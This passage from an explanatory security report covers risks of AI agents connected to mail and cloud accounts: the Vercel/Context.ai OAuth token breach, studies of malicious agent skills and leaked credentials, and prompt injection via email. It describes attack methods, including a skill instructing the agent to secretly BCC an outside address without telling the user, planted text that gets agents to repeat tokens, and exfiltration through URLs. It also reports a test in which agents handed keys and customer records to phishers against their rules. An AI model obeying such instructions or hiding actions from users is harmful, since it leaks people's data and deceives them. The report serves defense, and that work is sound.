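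It is also unclear how the attacker got from a token for Google data to control of the employee's account. An OAuth token normally lets a program call the services in its scopes, but not log in as the user. If this one covered mail, the attacker could have used a password-reset link or found a login in an old message. Trend Micro suggests the attacker could have entered Vercel's systems through single sign-on, another connected tool, or credentials from mail or Drive, but Vercel hasn't disclosed which route it was.

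Inside Vercel, the attacker went through the environment variables of customers' projects, where developers keep database passwords and keys for other services. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading it back, but this setting was optional and off by default. The attacker could read any variable not marked this way. Vercel said in April that it had no evidence of access to sensitive values. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Vercel then made "sensitive" the default for new variables.

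### How many people were affected

Vercel has never said how many customers were affected, even when it closed the incident on October 16 (Vercel, 2026). It first described a "limited subset" of customers. On April 22, it announced that it had found a small number of additional compromised accounts, and some others that seemed unrelated to the attack. CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems* reports that the company and its partners had analyzed nearly a petabyte of logs by then.

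In the forum thread *Written Confirmation around April 2026 Breach*, one customer wrote that they had emailed Vercel's security team about ten times without a reply, and that a prospective client was waiting for confirmation. The customer was told in the thread that Vercel had emailed the owners of affected accounts, as well as all members of teams where it had found no evidence of compromise.

The number of people whose tokens the attacker took from Context.ai is unknown. Vercel says the compromise potentially affected the application's "hundreds of users across many organizations". That figure is probably closer to an upper limit than a count of victims, since Context.ai refers only to "some" of its consumer users.

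One customer's account suggests that stolen keys were circulating before Vercel warned anyone. He said OpenAI told him on April 10, nine days before Vercel's announcement, that one of his API keys had leaked. He also said he had stored the key only in Vercel. Trend Micro, which recounts this, rightly cautions that it is a single report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew about the breach on that date.

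The seller asked $2 million for the data and used the name of a criminal group, ShinyHunters. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, thought the seller was probably an imposter, and known members of the group denied involvement. The claim about npm tokens would be the most serious if true, because Vercel publishes Next.js, a web framework downloaded more than nine million times a week. A thief who could publish a new version of Next.js could carry out a far larger supply-chain attack. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and found no tampering.

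### Why the thief needed no password

A user enters a password and a second factor when they log in to Google to approve an application. Google doesn't ask for either again when the application uses the refresh token, because the token is meant to let the application work while the user is away.

As with gog, a thief normally also needs the application's ID and secret. But Context.ai's servers needed these to work, so an intruder there may well have been able to take them along with the tokens. Neither company has said whether the attacker used a refresh token or only short-lived access tokens, which the attacker would have had to replace about every hour.

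Vercel also advised its customers to turn on multi-factor authentication, which helps protect against stolen passwords but would not have stopped someone with a valid token.

The use of a stolen token is also easy to miss. In SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026), Yagub Rahimov, who runs the security company Polygraf AI, points out that such tokens don't appear in login logs. Google keeps a separate log of OAuth activity, and Wiz explains how to search it for calls from unusual addresses. Such a search might not reveal much if the thief worked from the vendor's own servers, because the calls would come from the usual addresses.

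### How long a grant lasts

Nango's *Google OAuth invalid grant* lists the usual reasons a Google refresh token stops working:

- The user revokes the application's access, or an administrator's policy blocks it.
- Nobody uses the token for six months.
- The token covers Gmail and the user changes their password.
- The user has more than 100 live tokens for the same application, and Google cancels the oldest.
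- The user granted access for a limited time, and that time has passed.

The six-month rule offers limited protection because any use of the token keeps it valid. A service the user forgot long ago may still be using the token to check their mail every hour. A thief who uses the token also keeps it from expiring.

Changing a Google password generally cancels OAuth tokens for Gmail, although Trend Micro and others warn that OAuth tokens survive a password change. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* says that a new password cancels both the access tokens and the refresh tokens of applications that use mail scopes. Exceptions include programs built with Google's Apps Script, and some mail connections that are already open can continue for about an hour. A token that covers only Drive or Calendar apparently survives. Someone who suspects a theft should therefore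 revoke the grant itself, even if they have already changed the password.

Shorter default grants would protect people who try a service once and forget it. *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2025) describes how users could set a time limit on a grant if the data is sensitive or they don't know how long they will use the application. A later draft from a working group of the IETF, an internet standards body, would give providers a standard way to tell applications when a token and the user's authorization expire. Applications could then ask users to renew before the authorization expires, which would remove one practical objection to short grants.

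### What revoking a grant does not undo

Revoking a grant stops Google from accepting its refresh token, including any stolen copies. It doesn't recover mail or files the thief has already copied, or change any password or key the thief found in them. If the thief used the mailbox to log in to another service, the user has to end that session separately.

It also covers only one application ID, and Context.ai had at least two. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security found that its Chrome extension used a second one, with permission to read the user's Drive files. Vercel's public warning lists only the ID of the main application. An administrator who searched for that ID alone would have missed the extension's access. (OX Security thinks the attack on Vercel began with the extension, which neither company has confirmed.)

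Shutting down a service doesn't necessarily revoke the access tokens it stored. When Context.ai detected the intruder in March, it hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer and closed the servers. It learned about the stolen tokens only in April, partly from Vercel. By then the thief had copies, which could be used even with Context.ai's servers offline.

Context.ai could have revoked every token in March without waiting for proof of theft. Doing so normally disrupts a company's business because all its users have to reconnect their accounts, but Context.ai was closing the product anyway, so the disruption would have been minor. Whether this would have protected Vercel depends on when the attacker first used the employee's token. Trend Micro puts this in March, but neither Context.ai nor Vercel has published a date.

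Vercel's customers had a similar problem with their own secrets. Vercel warned them that deleting a project or account was not enough, because a stolen database password still works after the project is gone. Customers have to cancel the old password at the service that issued it, enter the new one in Vercel, and redeploy the site, since existing deployments keep using the old value.

### On the user's machine or with a vendor

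gog keeps its token on the user's own computer, while AI Office Suite kept its users' tokens together in the cloud. The difference matters most when someone breaks in. An infostealer on one laptop gets the tokens on that laptop, but an intruder at a vendor may get everyone's. A thief therefore has more reason to spend weeks on a vendor than on any one user.

In a well-known precedent from 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft Drift, a chat tool that companies connect to their sales software, and used them to copy data from Salesforce, where those companies kept customer records. According to Rahimov, the attackers reached hundreds of customers this way without setting off a login alert.

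Two similar breaches followed in the fall of 2026. In October, OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, warned that a break-in at its hosted console may have exposed the AI service keys of 1.4% of its users, according to *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026). *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on the German web host Mittwald, which ran an MCP server so that customers' agents could manage their hosting. An attacker used a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects.

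A local tool avoids this kind of mass theft, and its user doesn't have to rely on a vendor to notice and report a break-in. PebbleFlow's *A Roblox cheat, a month of silence, and an enterprise OAuth breach* (2026) makes this argument and notes that Context.ai's newer product, which runs on customers' own systems, was not affected. PebbleFlow sells software that stores tokens on the user's device, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about central storage is sound.

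Local storage doesn't protect against malware on the computer, and this attack may have started with such malware. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, said later in April that criminals were distributing malware to find tokens on people's computers, including keys to Vercel accounts. A good vendor may well protect its servers better than most people protect a laptop they also install games on. A local tool can also be malicious, like postmark-mcp, and a token with broad scopes is just as useful to a thief wherever it was stolen from.

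For mail, the local option still seems better for someone who keeps their computer reasonably free of malware and grants only read access. It helps much less if they regularly run unknown downloads. Credential brokers, covered in a later section, are meant to keep the token away from both the agent and its tools.

### What an administrator can restrict

The Vercel employee made a decision for the whole company by clicking through a consent screen. Google gives Workspace administrators several ways to prevent this, but by default it lets users connect any third-party application, which can then ask for any of the user's Google data. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the employee to grant such broad access. Google's default settings would have allowed this, but Vercel hasn't said which settings it used.

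An administrator can instead block all unapproved applications, or limit them to the user's name, email address and picture. Employees can then request access to the applications they need. The administrator can choose which scopes each approved application may request. For example, AI Office Suite could have had access to some Drive files but not to mail.

Limiting scopes is more reliable than judging which vendors are safe. Before March 2026, a reviewer might have approved Context.ai because it was a legitimate company with a working product. Narrow scopes would have limited the damage even after that mistake.

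Administrators can also restrict a whole service, such as Gmail, to applications they trust. Other applications stop working, and Google revokes their tokens, including those from old grants. A less drastic setting blocks only the scopes Google considers high-risk. For Gmail, these include permission to read mail, to send it and even to see only the headers. Employees can still give an application access to individual Drive files they select, which may be all an agent needs to build a presentation.

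These restrictions also apply to tools like gog, but an administrator can't block gog by its application ID, because each user registers it under a different ID. Blocking all unapproved applications does stop it, but every employee with a good reason to use gog then needs a separate approval, and some may forward their work mail to a private account to avoid the wait.

Old grants also need regular checks. Google shows administrators which applications have accessed the organization's data, how many people use each one and which Google services it has requested access to. Trend Micro recommends revoking access for any application unused for 90 days. But the date of last use can mislead, because a forgotten service that still syncs in the background looks active, and so does a stolen token. Asking employees whether they still need the application is a better check.

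People with personal accounts have no administrator to do this for them, but they can go into their Google account settings and remove connected applications they no longer use, starting with any that can read their mail.

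## Two large studies of theft and carelessness in published skills

The incidents described so far became public because somebody noticed a problem, so it is hard to tell how common dangerous tools are from these cases alone. In early 2026, two overlapping groups of researchers tried to measure this by collecting published skills and running the suspicious ones. Liu and colleagues looked for deliberate attacks among 98,380 skills and confirmed 157. Chen and colleagues looked for exposed passwords, keys and tokens in a sample of 17,022 skills and found them in 520. Careless developers wrote 437 of these, and the other 83 were malicious.

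### Searching 98,380 skills for attacks

Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January 2026 from two registries, SkillsMP and skills.rest, and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. They searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns without running anything. One pattern was code that reads keys from environment variables, and another was a command that downloads a script and runs it at once. A language model also read each SKILL.md for instructions meant to manipulate an agent.
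2. They ran every skill that matched a pattern in an isolated container with fake API keys and SSH keys. The fake keys were bait. A calculator has no reason to send an SSH key anywhere, so a fake key in its outgoing traffic is strong evidence of theft. The researchers also watched for connections to undocumented addresses, hidden code and unexpected use of administrator rights.
3. Two researchers separately reviewed each skill that had shown one of these signs, comparing what it did with what its description promised. They counted a skill as malicious only if both thought that abuse was at least probable.

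| Stage | Skills | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Did something suspicious when run | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious | 157 | 20.6% |

The 157 skills are 0.16% of the collection. The registries later removed or delisted all of them, which gives the verdicts some support, though a registry has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported. The paper also reports that 99.6% of the method's positive verdicts were correct, but this figure is less useful because the malicious skills in the test came from the same 157.

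### What a one-minute test can miss

The count of 157 is a lower bound. Each skill ran three to five times, for no more than 60 seconds per run. Malware that waits a day, acts only on a company's computer, or stores something in one session and uses it in the next could have done nothing during these tests. The researchers also left out nearly all the skills that matched none of their patterns.

It is unclear how many attacks they missed. To get an idea, two researchers re-examined 413 of the 4,130 skills that had matched a pattern but nobody had confirmed as malicious. They classified 4.9% as legitimate security tools and 1.9% as attacks that needed several sessions to work. They said the remaining 93.2% contained "dormant triggers" that the one-minute test had not set off.

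If all of those were malicious, the collection would contain about 3,850 more malicious skills than the researchers confirmed, raising the share from 0.16% to about 4%. But the paper gives no evidence that their authors meant harm, which its definition of a malicious skill requires, although an appendix calls them "dormant malware". Ordinary code often waits for a condition too. For example, a skill that files invoices does nothing until it gets an invoice. The researchers reported only the 157 to the registries, and they would presumably have reported thousands more if they had been sure of them. Most of the 4,130 are best treated as unresolved.

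### Why most alarms were not confirmed attacks

The search flagged 4,287 skills that matched a pattern, and 157 of them (3.7%) were confirmed attacks.

This can happen even with a good search. Suppose that every unconfirmed skill was harmless and that the search missed no malicious ones. Then it wrongly flagged 4,130 of 98,223 harmless skills, or 4.2%. Because harmless skills outnumbered the 157 malicious ones by more than 600 to 1, even that small percentage produced far more false alarms than there were malicious skills.

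The same check's warnings would have been correct much more often on ClawHub around February 1, when Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. It would have flagged all 341, plus about 106 of the 2,516 others, so roughly three warnings in four would have been correct. The only difference is that attacks were more common there. A user therefore can't tell how seriously to take a warning without knowing roughly how common malicious skills are in the registry.

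Running the skills helped a lot, since 21% of those that did something suspicious were malicious. Most of the rest were legitimate tools whose normal functions are sensitive, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defenses.

### Attacks written in plain language

In the 157 skills, Liu and colleagues labeled 632 vulnerabilities, such as a command that steals keys or an instruction to hide something from the user. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md files and 8.5% were in scripts. Most of the rest were in configuration files.

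Only 209 of the 632, counting every location, were attempts to manipulate the model, so the 84.2% were not all of that kind. Many of the others were commands that the attacker had written into the instructions for the agent to run. A scanner that checks only scripts would miss both kinds.

One actor made 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%, and disguised each one as a tool for a different brand, in fields from finance to health care. They shared 26 identical lines, including the reassuring "Your credentials, your choice", and installed a script from a remote server.

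This actor's skills contained 370 of the 632 vulnerabilities, so the 84.2% figure partly reflects one person's template. But most of the other 262 vulnerabilities were also in SKILL.md files. Even if all 370 of this actor's were, at least 162 of the others (62%) were too.

Another skill was a near-perfect copy of a genuine one for making presentations. The attacker had added three lines to a file of almost 500, instructing the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to a stranger's server. Someone who knew the original and skimmed the copy would probably have missed the added lines.

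### An email skill with a hidden recipient

One of the confirmed skills was called "email". Its SKILL.md instructed the agent to BCC a fixed address on outgoing messages, and not to ask the user's permission or mention it in the conversation.

The result is the same as with postmark-mcp, but there the server's code added the address after the agent had finished writing. Here the agent adds it, so there are more chances to stop it. A user can find the instruction without knowing how to program, and the model may refuse to follow it. If the user has to approve each message, they can see the address as long as the approval screen shows the BCC field. A rule outside the agent that limits recipients would also work, as it would with postmark-mcp.

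Liu and colleagues judged this to be deliberate abuse, and the wording looks bad. They don't publish the address, so outsiders can't check whose it is. The skill could be innocent, since the registries list whatever their crawlers find on GitHub, and someone may have written it for themselves to keep copies of their own mail. A stranger who installed it would still leak their messages.

### Looking for careless developers

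Chen and colleagues took a random tenth of the 170,226 skills listed on SkillsMP on February 12, 2026. They searched this sample for risky handling of credentials, which left 3,156 candidates, and ran each candidate with a Claude Code agent in a sandbox. The credentials in the sandbox were fake, and each carried a unique marker so the researchers could trace a leak to a particular skill.

They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task, then three more times with hostile text planted in something it would read, such as a web page with instructions to output the API key. Each run had a 120-second limit. Three researchers reviewed all 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and cleared 907, mostly because the skill was openly sending a credential to a service that needed it. That left the 437 careless and 83 malicious skills, together 3.1% of the sample. At that rate, the whole registry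 would contain about 5,200 affected skills, including some 830 malicious ones.

### How a token gets into the conversation

The most common leak comes from a line that a developer used for debugging. One example is a skill called google-workspace, which connects an agent to a Google account. (It isn't one of the fakes from ClawHub with similar names.) The leak works like this:

1. The user approves access on Google's consent screen, and the skill's script receives an access token and a refresh token.
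2. The script prints both tokens. This is convenient for a developer who is testing at their own desk, because nobody else sees the output.
3. When an agent runs the script, the agent's software captures everything it prints and adds it to the model's context. The tokens are now part of the conversation, and the model provider receives them as well.
4. Anybody who can get the model to repeat what it has read can now get the tokens. A person with access to the chat can type "show me the tokens in the output". An attacker can put a similar request in a page the agent reads, and Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak in their sandbox with planted text of this kind.

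As with gog, a thief needs the application's ID and secret to use the refresh token, but the access token works without them until it expires.

Chen and colleagues call this kind of leak "information exposure". It accounts for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in careless skills, or 73.5%. Those 1,007 are 59% of all 1,708 issues, including those in malicious skills. Both percentages are shares of issues, not skills. Only 352 of the 17,022 sampled skills, about 2%, had a leak of this kind.

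The user has little reason to suspect anything, because the skill works. Users who can read code can look for lines that print a token. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the agent's software should remove anything that looks like a credential from a tool's output before the output reaches the model. This should work well for keys with a recognizable format but less well for ordinary passwords. Once a token has appeared in a conversation, the user should revoke the access it grants, because copies may exist elsewhere even if the conversation is deleted.

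### How easily someone could use the leaks

According to Chen and colleagues, 466 of the 520 affected skills (89.6%) leaked a credential while running. The other 54 contained a secret in their source code but did not leak it at run time. For 481 of the 520 (92.5%), the danger arose when the skill ran, not when the user installed or configured it, and an attacker needed no special privileges.

"Exploitable" here means that a fake secret leaked to a place where an attacker could have read it. Nobody broke into a real account. The paper also says that the 466 leaked during normal use, but by its own breakdown, only 283 of the 520 leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237, more than half of the careless skills, behaved normally until the researchers planted hostile text.

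This distinction matters less for an agent that reads email than for a skill that reads only the user's own files, because anyone who knows the user's address can send the agent hostile text.

### Secrets in the code and in its copies

In 107 skills, the developer had written a secret, such as an API key, directly into the published files. This mostly endangers the developer, since anyone who downloads the skill can use the key at the developer's expense.

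About 72% of these cases had signs of AI-assisted development in their commit messages, the notes developers attach to each change. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI coding tools are spreading the habit. This may be true, but they don't report what share of the other skills were written with AI. If that share is also about 72%, the tools aren't making the habit more common.

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found far fewer usable secrets. They searched 238,180 skills from three registries and GitHub, tested the credentials where they could, and found 12 that worked. The two results don't contradict each other, because a count of published secrets also includes expired ones and types that are hard to test. A skill reported to "contain credentials" may therefore have none that still work.

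After hearing from Chen and colleagues, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with secrets in the files. The same secrets remained in more than 50 independent forks, because deleting a line from the original repository doesn't change other people's copies. The developer has to cancel the secret at the service that issued it, which makes every copy useless. Malicious code can't be disabled this way, and one payload had spread to 330 files in 70 repositories under 15 skill names.

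Abandoned repositories are a related problem. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, another registry, whose listings pointed to seven repositories an outsider could take over. GitHub lets owners rename their accounts, and someone else may then be able to register the old name and publish a different skill at the old address. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers registered the old names themselves to keep attackers out.

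### Why published rates differ so much

Published rates of bad skills range from well under 1% to more than a quarter. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that 26.1% of skills were "vulnerable". The security company ESET (2026), in its threat report for the first half of the year, described a scan of almost 900,000 skills, of which it blocked over 3,000 (about 0.3%) as malicious.

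| Source | Registry and date | What the rate covers | Confirmation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | SkillsMP and skills.rest, January 2026 | Deliberate attacks | Sandbox runs and two reviewers | 0.16% |
| ESET | "Popular repositories", March to May 2026 | Skills that ESET blocked as malicious | ESET's own scanning and analysis | About 0.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | SkillsMP, February 2026 | Exposed credentials, by carelessness or design | Sandbox runs and three reviewers | 3.1% (0.49% malicious) |
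| Koi Security | ClawHub, about February 1, 2026 | Malicious skills | One researcher checked every finding | 11.9% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | SkillsMP and skills.rest, December 2025 | Any of 14 risky patterns, deliberate or not | Automated, with a manual check of the method on 200 skills | 26.1% |

The lowest and highest rates come from the same two registries, a month apart, so most of the gap comes from differing definitions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* uses "vulnerability" for malicious code, insecure code, and patterns that could enable harm. A skill can count as vulnerable because its developer didn't pin the versions of its libraries or it asks for more permissions than it needs. The researchers didn't run the skills.

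According to that paper, 5.2% of skills had severe patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". One of these patterns is downloading a script and running it, which many legitimate installers do. When Liu and colleagues ran the suspicious skills from these registries a month later, they confirmed malicious intent in 0.16% of the collection. Even allowing for everything a one-minute test misses, the severe patterns seem to have been a poor guide to intent.

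A single attacker can change the measured rate of malicious skills more than any difference in method can. Koi's 11.9% depends on the registry and the week, because one campaign was uploading skills to ClawHub by the hundred. Without that campaign's 335 skills, Koi's audit would have found 6 malicious skills among about 2,500, or 0.2%. The rate from Liu and colleagues would also fall by more than half, to 0.07%, without the one actor who imitated brands.

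ESET defines malicious skills broadly. It counts skills for attacking company networks, which authorized security testers also use. It also blocked a video tool that loads the user's API key, because its developers could later change it to send the key to themselves. Liu and colleagues would probably not have confirmed that tool as malicious. In about three months, the number of skills ESET had scanned grew from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the share it blocked fell from 1% to 0.3% even though the number blocked rose from about 600 to over 3,000.

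Careful reviewers also disagree about individual cases. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a review of 359 skills that two automated detectors had flagged. The reviewers judged 131 to be malicious, 80 to be tools for offensive security work and 27 to be false alarms, and couldn't settle the other 121. Of the 238 settled cases, 55% were malicious, or 89% counting the offensive tools.

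The number of confirmed cases also depends on how much time people spend confirming them. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in a historical copy of ClawHub, far fewer than Koi's 341, but Snyk says it didn't have time to review everything it had flagged.

Unreviewed scanner results vary the most. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%), but all five flagged only 33 (0.12%), so an article could accurately report either percentage.

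The same researchers then checked whether flagged skills made sense as part of the GitHub projects they came from. A language model compared each skill with the project's documentation and code, and only 15 of 2,887 flagged cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This figure excludes ClawHub, where the largest known campaign took place. An attacker can also write convincing documentation or copy somebody else's project, as the author of the presentation skill did. The check is good evidence that scanners raise too many alarms, but weaker evidence that the cleared skills are safe.

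The rates are much closer when researchers look only for deliberate attacks across large registries. Liu and colleagues found 0.16%, ESET about 0.3% and Chen and colleagues 0.49%. Wang and colleagues confirmed 400 malicious skills in seven registries, or 0.27% of those they scanned. A reasonable estimate is therefore that a few skills in every thousand are malicious in an ordinary month, with much higher rates on a registry under attack. This estimate is probably low, since each method misses some attacks.

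These surveys aren't fully independent, because the same malicious skills turn up in several places. One of the 83 that Chen and colleagues found, bybit-trading, fetched its malware from a server that Koi Security had already linked to the ClawHub campaign.

### What neither study measures

Neither study shows how many people were harmed. Liu et al. and Chen et al. both used fake credentials, so they could see what a skill would steal or expose, but not whether it had stolen from a real user. They don't report how many people installed the bad skills, or whether anyone used a token that a carelessly written skill had printed.

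Some of the malicious skills may have had no victims. Chen and colleagues describe one called badguy1, which contains a keylogger, a cryptocurrency miner and code that steals SSH keys. Its name suggests that it was a demonstration or a test file. MalSkillBench took 27 of its malicious skills from scanners' publicly available test files.

The rates also weight every skill equally, although people use a few skills heavily and most hardly at all. Of the 62,219 skills on skills.sh for which Holzbauer and colleagues had scan results, only 755 had more than 1,000 installs. A rate of 0.16% overstates the danger to a typical user if the malicious skills are all obscure, but greatly understates it if one of them is among the most popular, as happened with the clones on skills.sh.

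Both studies cover only skills in public registries, so their rates can't be applied to skills that colleagues share inside a company or to MCP servers such as postmark-mcp.

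## Emails that give instructions to the agent

Someone who avoids every problem described so far can still lose their mail through prompt injection. Even if they use a non-malicious command-line tool, pin its version, keep the token safe and read every line of the skill, the agent still has to read the day's messages, some of which strangers wrote and could contain instructions to the agent.

### How a message becomes an instruction

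Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the problem to models' ability to follow instructions written in ordinary language. This ability makes them useful, but they can't reliably judge instructions by their source. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also mixes data with commands.

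Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a typical case. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to send them the last month of internal messages. The agent reads these instructions when it summarizes the user's inbox, and if the attack succeeds, it sends the messages to the attacker. The user may see nothing odd in the email, because a sender can format text so that software reads it but people overlook it. The attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

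Calendar invitations can carry instructions in the same way. Depending on the user's settings, a stranger's invitation may appear in the calendar before the user accepts it. If the user then asks the agent to summarize today's meetings, the invitation's title and description enter the model's context. Playbooks' *gog-restricted*, a community skill for gog, tells the agent to distrust subjects, sender names and event titles as well as message bodies.

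The agent's software can make such emails more dangerous. OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot, can start an agent whenever new mail arrives. Until late January 2026, it passed the body of each message to the agent as a trusted prompt, according to Clawdbot's *fix(security): prevent prompt injection via external hooks*. An email telling the agent to delete everything would have looked like an instruction from its owner.

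Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against many commercial products. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without any action by the user. The vendors fixed almost all of Willison's cases promptly, usually by closing the route data could leave by. Someone who combines a mail tool, a browser and a shell from different developers has no vendor to close that route.

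### Varonis's test of an agent with a mailbox

In June 2026, the data security company Varonis tested whether ordinary phishing works on an agent (*Phishing for Lobsters*, 2026). The test used an OpenClaw agent named Pinchy, which monitored a Gmail inbox filled with invented but realistic business mail, including fake cloud keys and customer records. One part of the agent read each incoming email, identified the task in it and planned a response. Another part carried out the plan with a browser, a shell and access to Google Workspace. Varonis used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the models.

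Varonis ran each scenario with two sets of standing instructions. The "Generic" set covered only productivity, while the "Strict" set also required the agent to watch for phishing and to verify a sender's identity before acting on a request.

| Email to the agent | With Generic instructions | With Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Dan", the team lead, needs access to a test system during an outage | Sent cloud keys, database passwords and SSH logins | The same |
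| A colleague working from home wants this week's customer export | Sent the records of 247 customers | The same |
| A $100 gift card is waiting behind a link | Opened the link and entered made-up details, then recognized the fraud | Refused at once |
| A timesheet app asks for access to the Google account | Inspected the request and stopped before consenting | The same |

The email from "Dan" came from an outside Gmail account, so the agent had enough information to notice the fraud. In reasoning it produced afterwards, the agent recognized that it had broken its instructions. Varonis thinks the urgency of the supposed outage outweighed the rule about verifying senders, but the request for customer records also worked, and it wasn't urgent.

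The agent was much better at detecting technical tricks. The timesheet app used a real Google consent screen. The agent checked where Google would redirect it after consent, visited that site and judged it suspicious. If it had consented, the attacker would have held an OAuth grant like those stolen from Context.ai. Visiting the site was still risky because the page could have contained hostile instructions.

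Varonis doesn't report how many times it ran each scenario, or separate results for each model and scenario. It says only that GPT-5.4 was more reluctant to enter data on outside sites and that both models trusted the fake colleagues. The test shows that these failures happen, but not how often. Varonis also writes that the stricter instructions "measurably reduced compromise rates", but it publishes no rates, and the outcomes differ only for the gift card. It concludes that agents are better than people at spotting technical phishing, but gives no human results for comparison. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

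### Phishing and hidden instructions

All four emails made believable requests openly rather than hiding instructions, and two of them worked because the agent acted before checking who was asking. Varonis calls this "agent phishing" and distinguishes it from prompt injection, where the attacker plants a command in material the agent is only supposed to read. Varonis admits that the two overlap, since a request for credentials is also a kind of instruction.

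The distinction matters because the defenses differ. A model that followed instructions only from its user and treated all email as information would resist prompt injection. That would be enough for a summarizer, which only has to report that "Dan" is asking for a password.

It would not be enough for an assistant that answers colleagues' requests, because its job is to act on email. The assistant needs a way to check that the sender is really Dan, for example by comparing the sender's address with the company directory. It also needs rules about what even the real Dan can't get by email.

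### Two design rules

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination, in one agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He argues that nobody can guarantee a model will ignore hostile instructions, but that stealing data through them requires all three. If any one is missing, the theft fails even if the model follows the instructions. He advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination altogether.

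Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. A new session resets the count because its context starts empty, without the hostile text from the last one.

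Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changing data as well as sending it out. An agent that can delete mail but not send it can't leak anything, so it avoids the trifecta but breaks the Rule of Two. The broader version seems better for a mailbox, since an attacker may want the agent to delete a security alert.

### Ways out other than sending mail

An agent with a read-only mail token can still leak what it reads. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can send data out. If the agent loads a web address that contains the stolen text, the site's owner can read the text in the server's records. The address of an image in the agent's answer can leak text the same way when the chat program loads the image, and so can a link if the user clicks it.

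An agent can also leak data through a calendar. Playbooks notes that a response to an invitation goes to the organizer, who may be the attacker. Read-only calendar permission would block this, but an agent with a shell has many other ways to send data out.

The table applies both rules to five versions of a mail agent. All five read strangers' messages and have access to private mail.

| Agent | Way out | Avoids the trifecta | Follows the Rule of Two |
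|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer with read-only access and no other tools | None, if the chat program blocks images and links | Yes | Yes |
| The same summarizer with a browser or shell | Web addresses and commands | No | No |
| Agent that can delete mail but not send it | None | Yes | No |
| Assistant that writes drafts for the user to send | Only what the user sends | Yes, if the user checks the drafts | Yes, with the user's approval |
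| Assistant that replies by itself | Mail | No | No |

The setup in the second row is probably common, because many people add a mail tool to an agent that already has a shell. They can remove the shell and browser for this task, or use an egress allowlist (covered in the next section) to restrict where the agent can connect.

A hostile email could make even the summarizer in the first row leave out a warning from the bank or include a false phone number. Meta doesn't rely on its rule to prevent such misinformation, which it considers a less serious outcome.

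### Making a reply assistant safer

Meta describes an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot and suggests three ways to make it comply with the rule. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, it could work without private data, or it could send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has approved the text.

If the assistant read email only from trusted senders, it would miss messages from new customers. This restriction would also fail if someone hijacked a friend's account or the friend forwarded a hostile message. Working without private data makes little sense for a real mailbox, and Meta's own example of this approach is a test environment. Restricting what the assistant can send is the most practical choice. gog's "agent-safe" profile, which permits drafts but not sending, is one way to do this if the agent can't bypass it.

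Varonis recommends that agents get a person's approval before emailing an address they have never corresponded with. But in its test, the attacker wrote first. If receiving one email counts as correspondence, the agent could email the attacker without approval. A list of trusted recipients should therefore contain only people the user has chosen to write to.

Meta acknowledges that approval can also fail if users confirm everything without looking. Varonis would require approval only for riskier actions, such as sending credentials, financial requests and first contact with someone. Users then see fewer requests, but software has to recognize which messages are risky, and software that catches a password may miss a customer export.

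OpenClaw gives each incoming Gmail message its own session, but it warns that the agent still has its tools there. It recommends having a separate agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, summarize untrusted mail and pass the summary to the main agent. This should help, although a hostile instruction might survive in the summary.

### Marking and cleaning the text

gog has two options that change what the model sees. `--wrap-untrusted` puts markers around text that gog has fetched, such as a subject or message body, to show that it came from outside. OpenClaw explains that the option affects only JSON and raw output, so an agent that asks for ordinary text gets no markers. The agent also has to remember the option, unless the user turns it on through an environment variable. In the copy held by Tessl, gog's skill for Gmail tells agents to use it.

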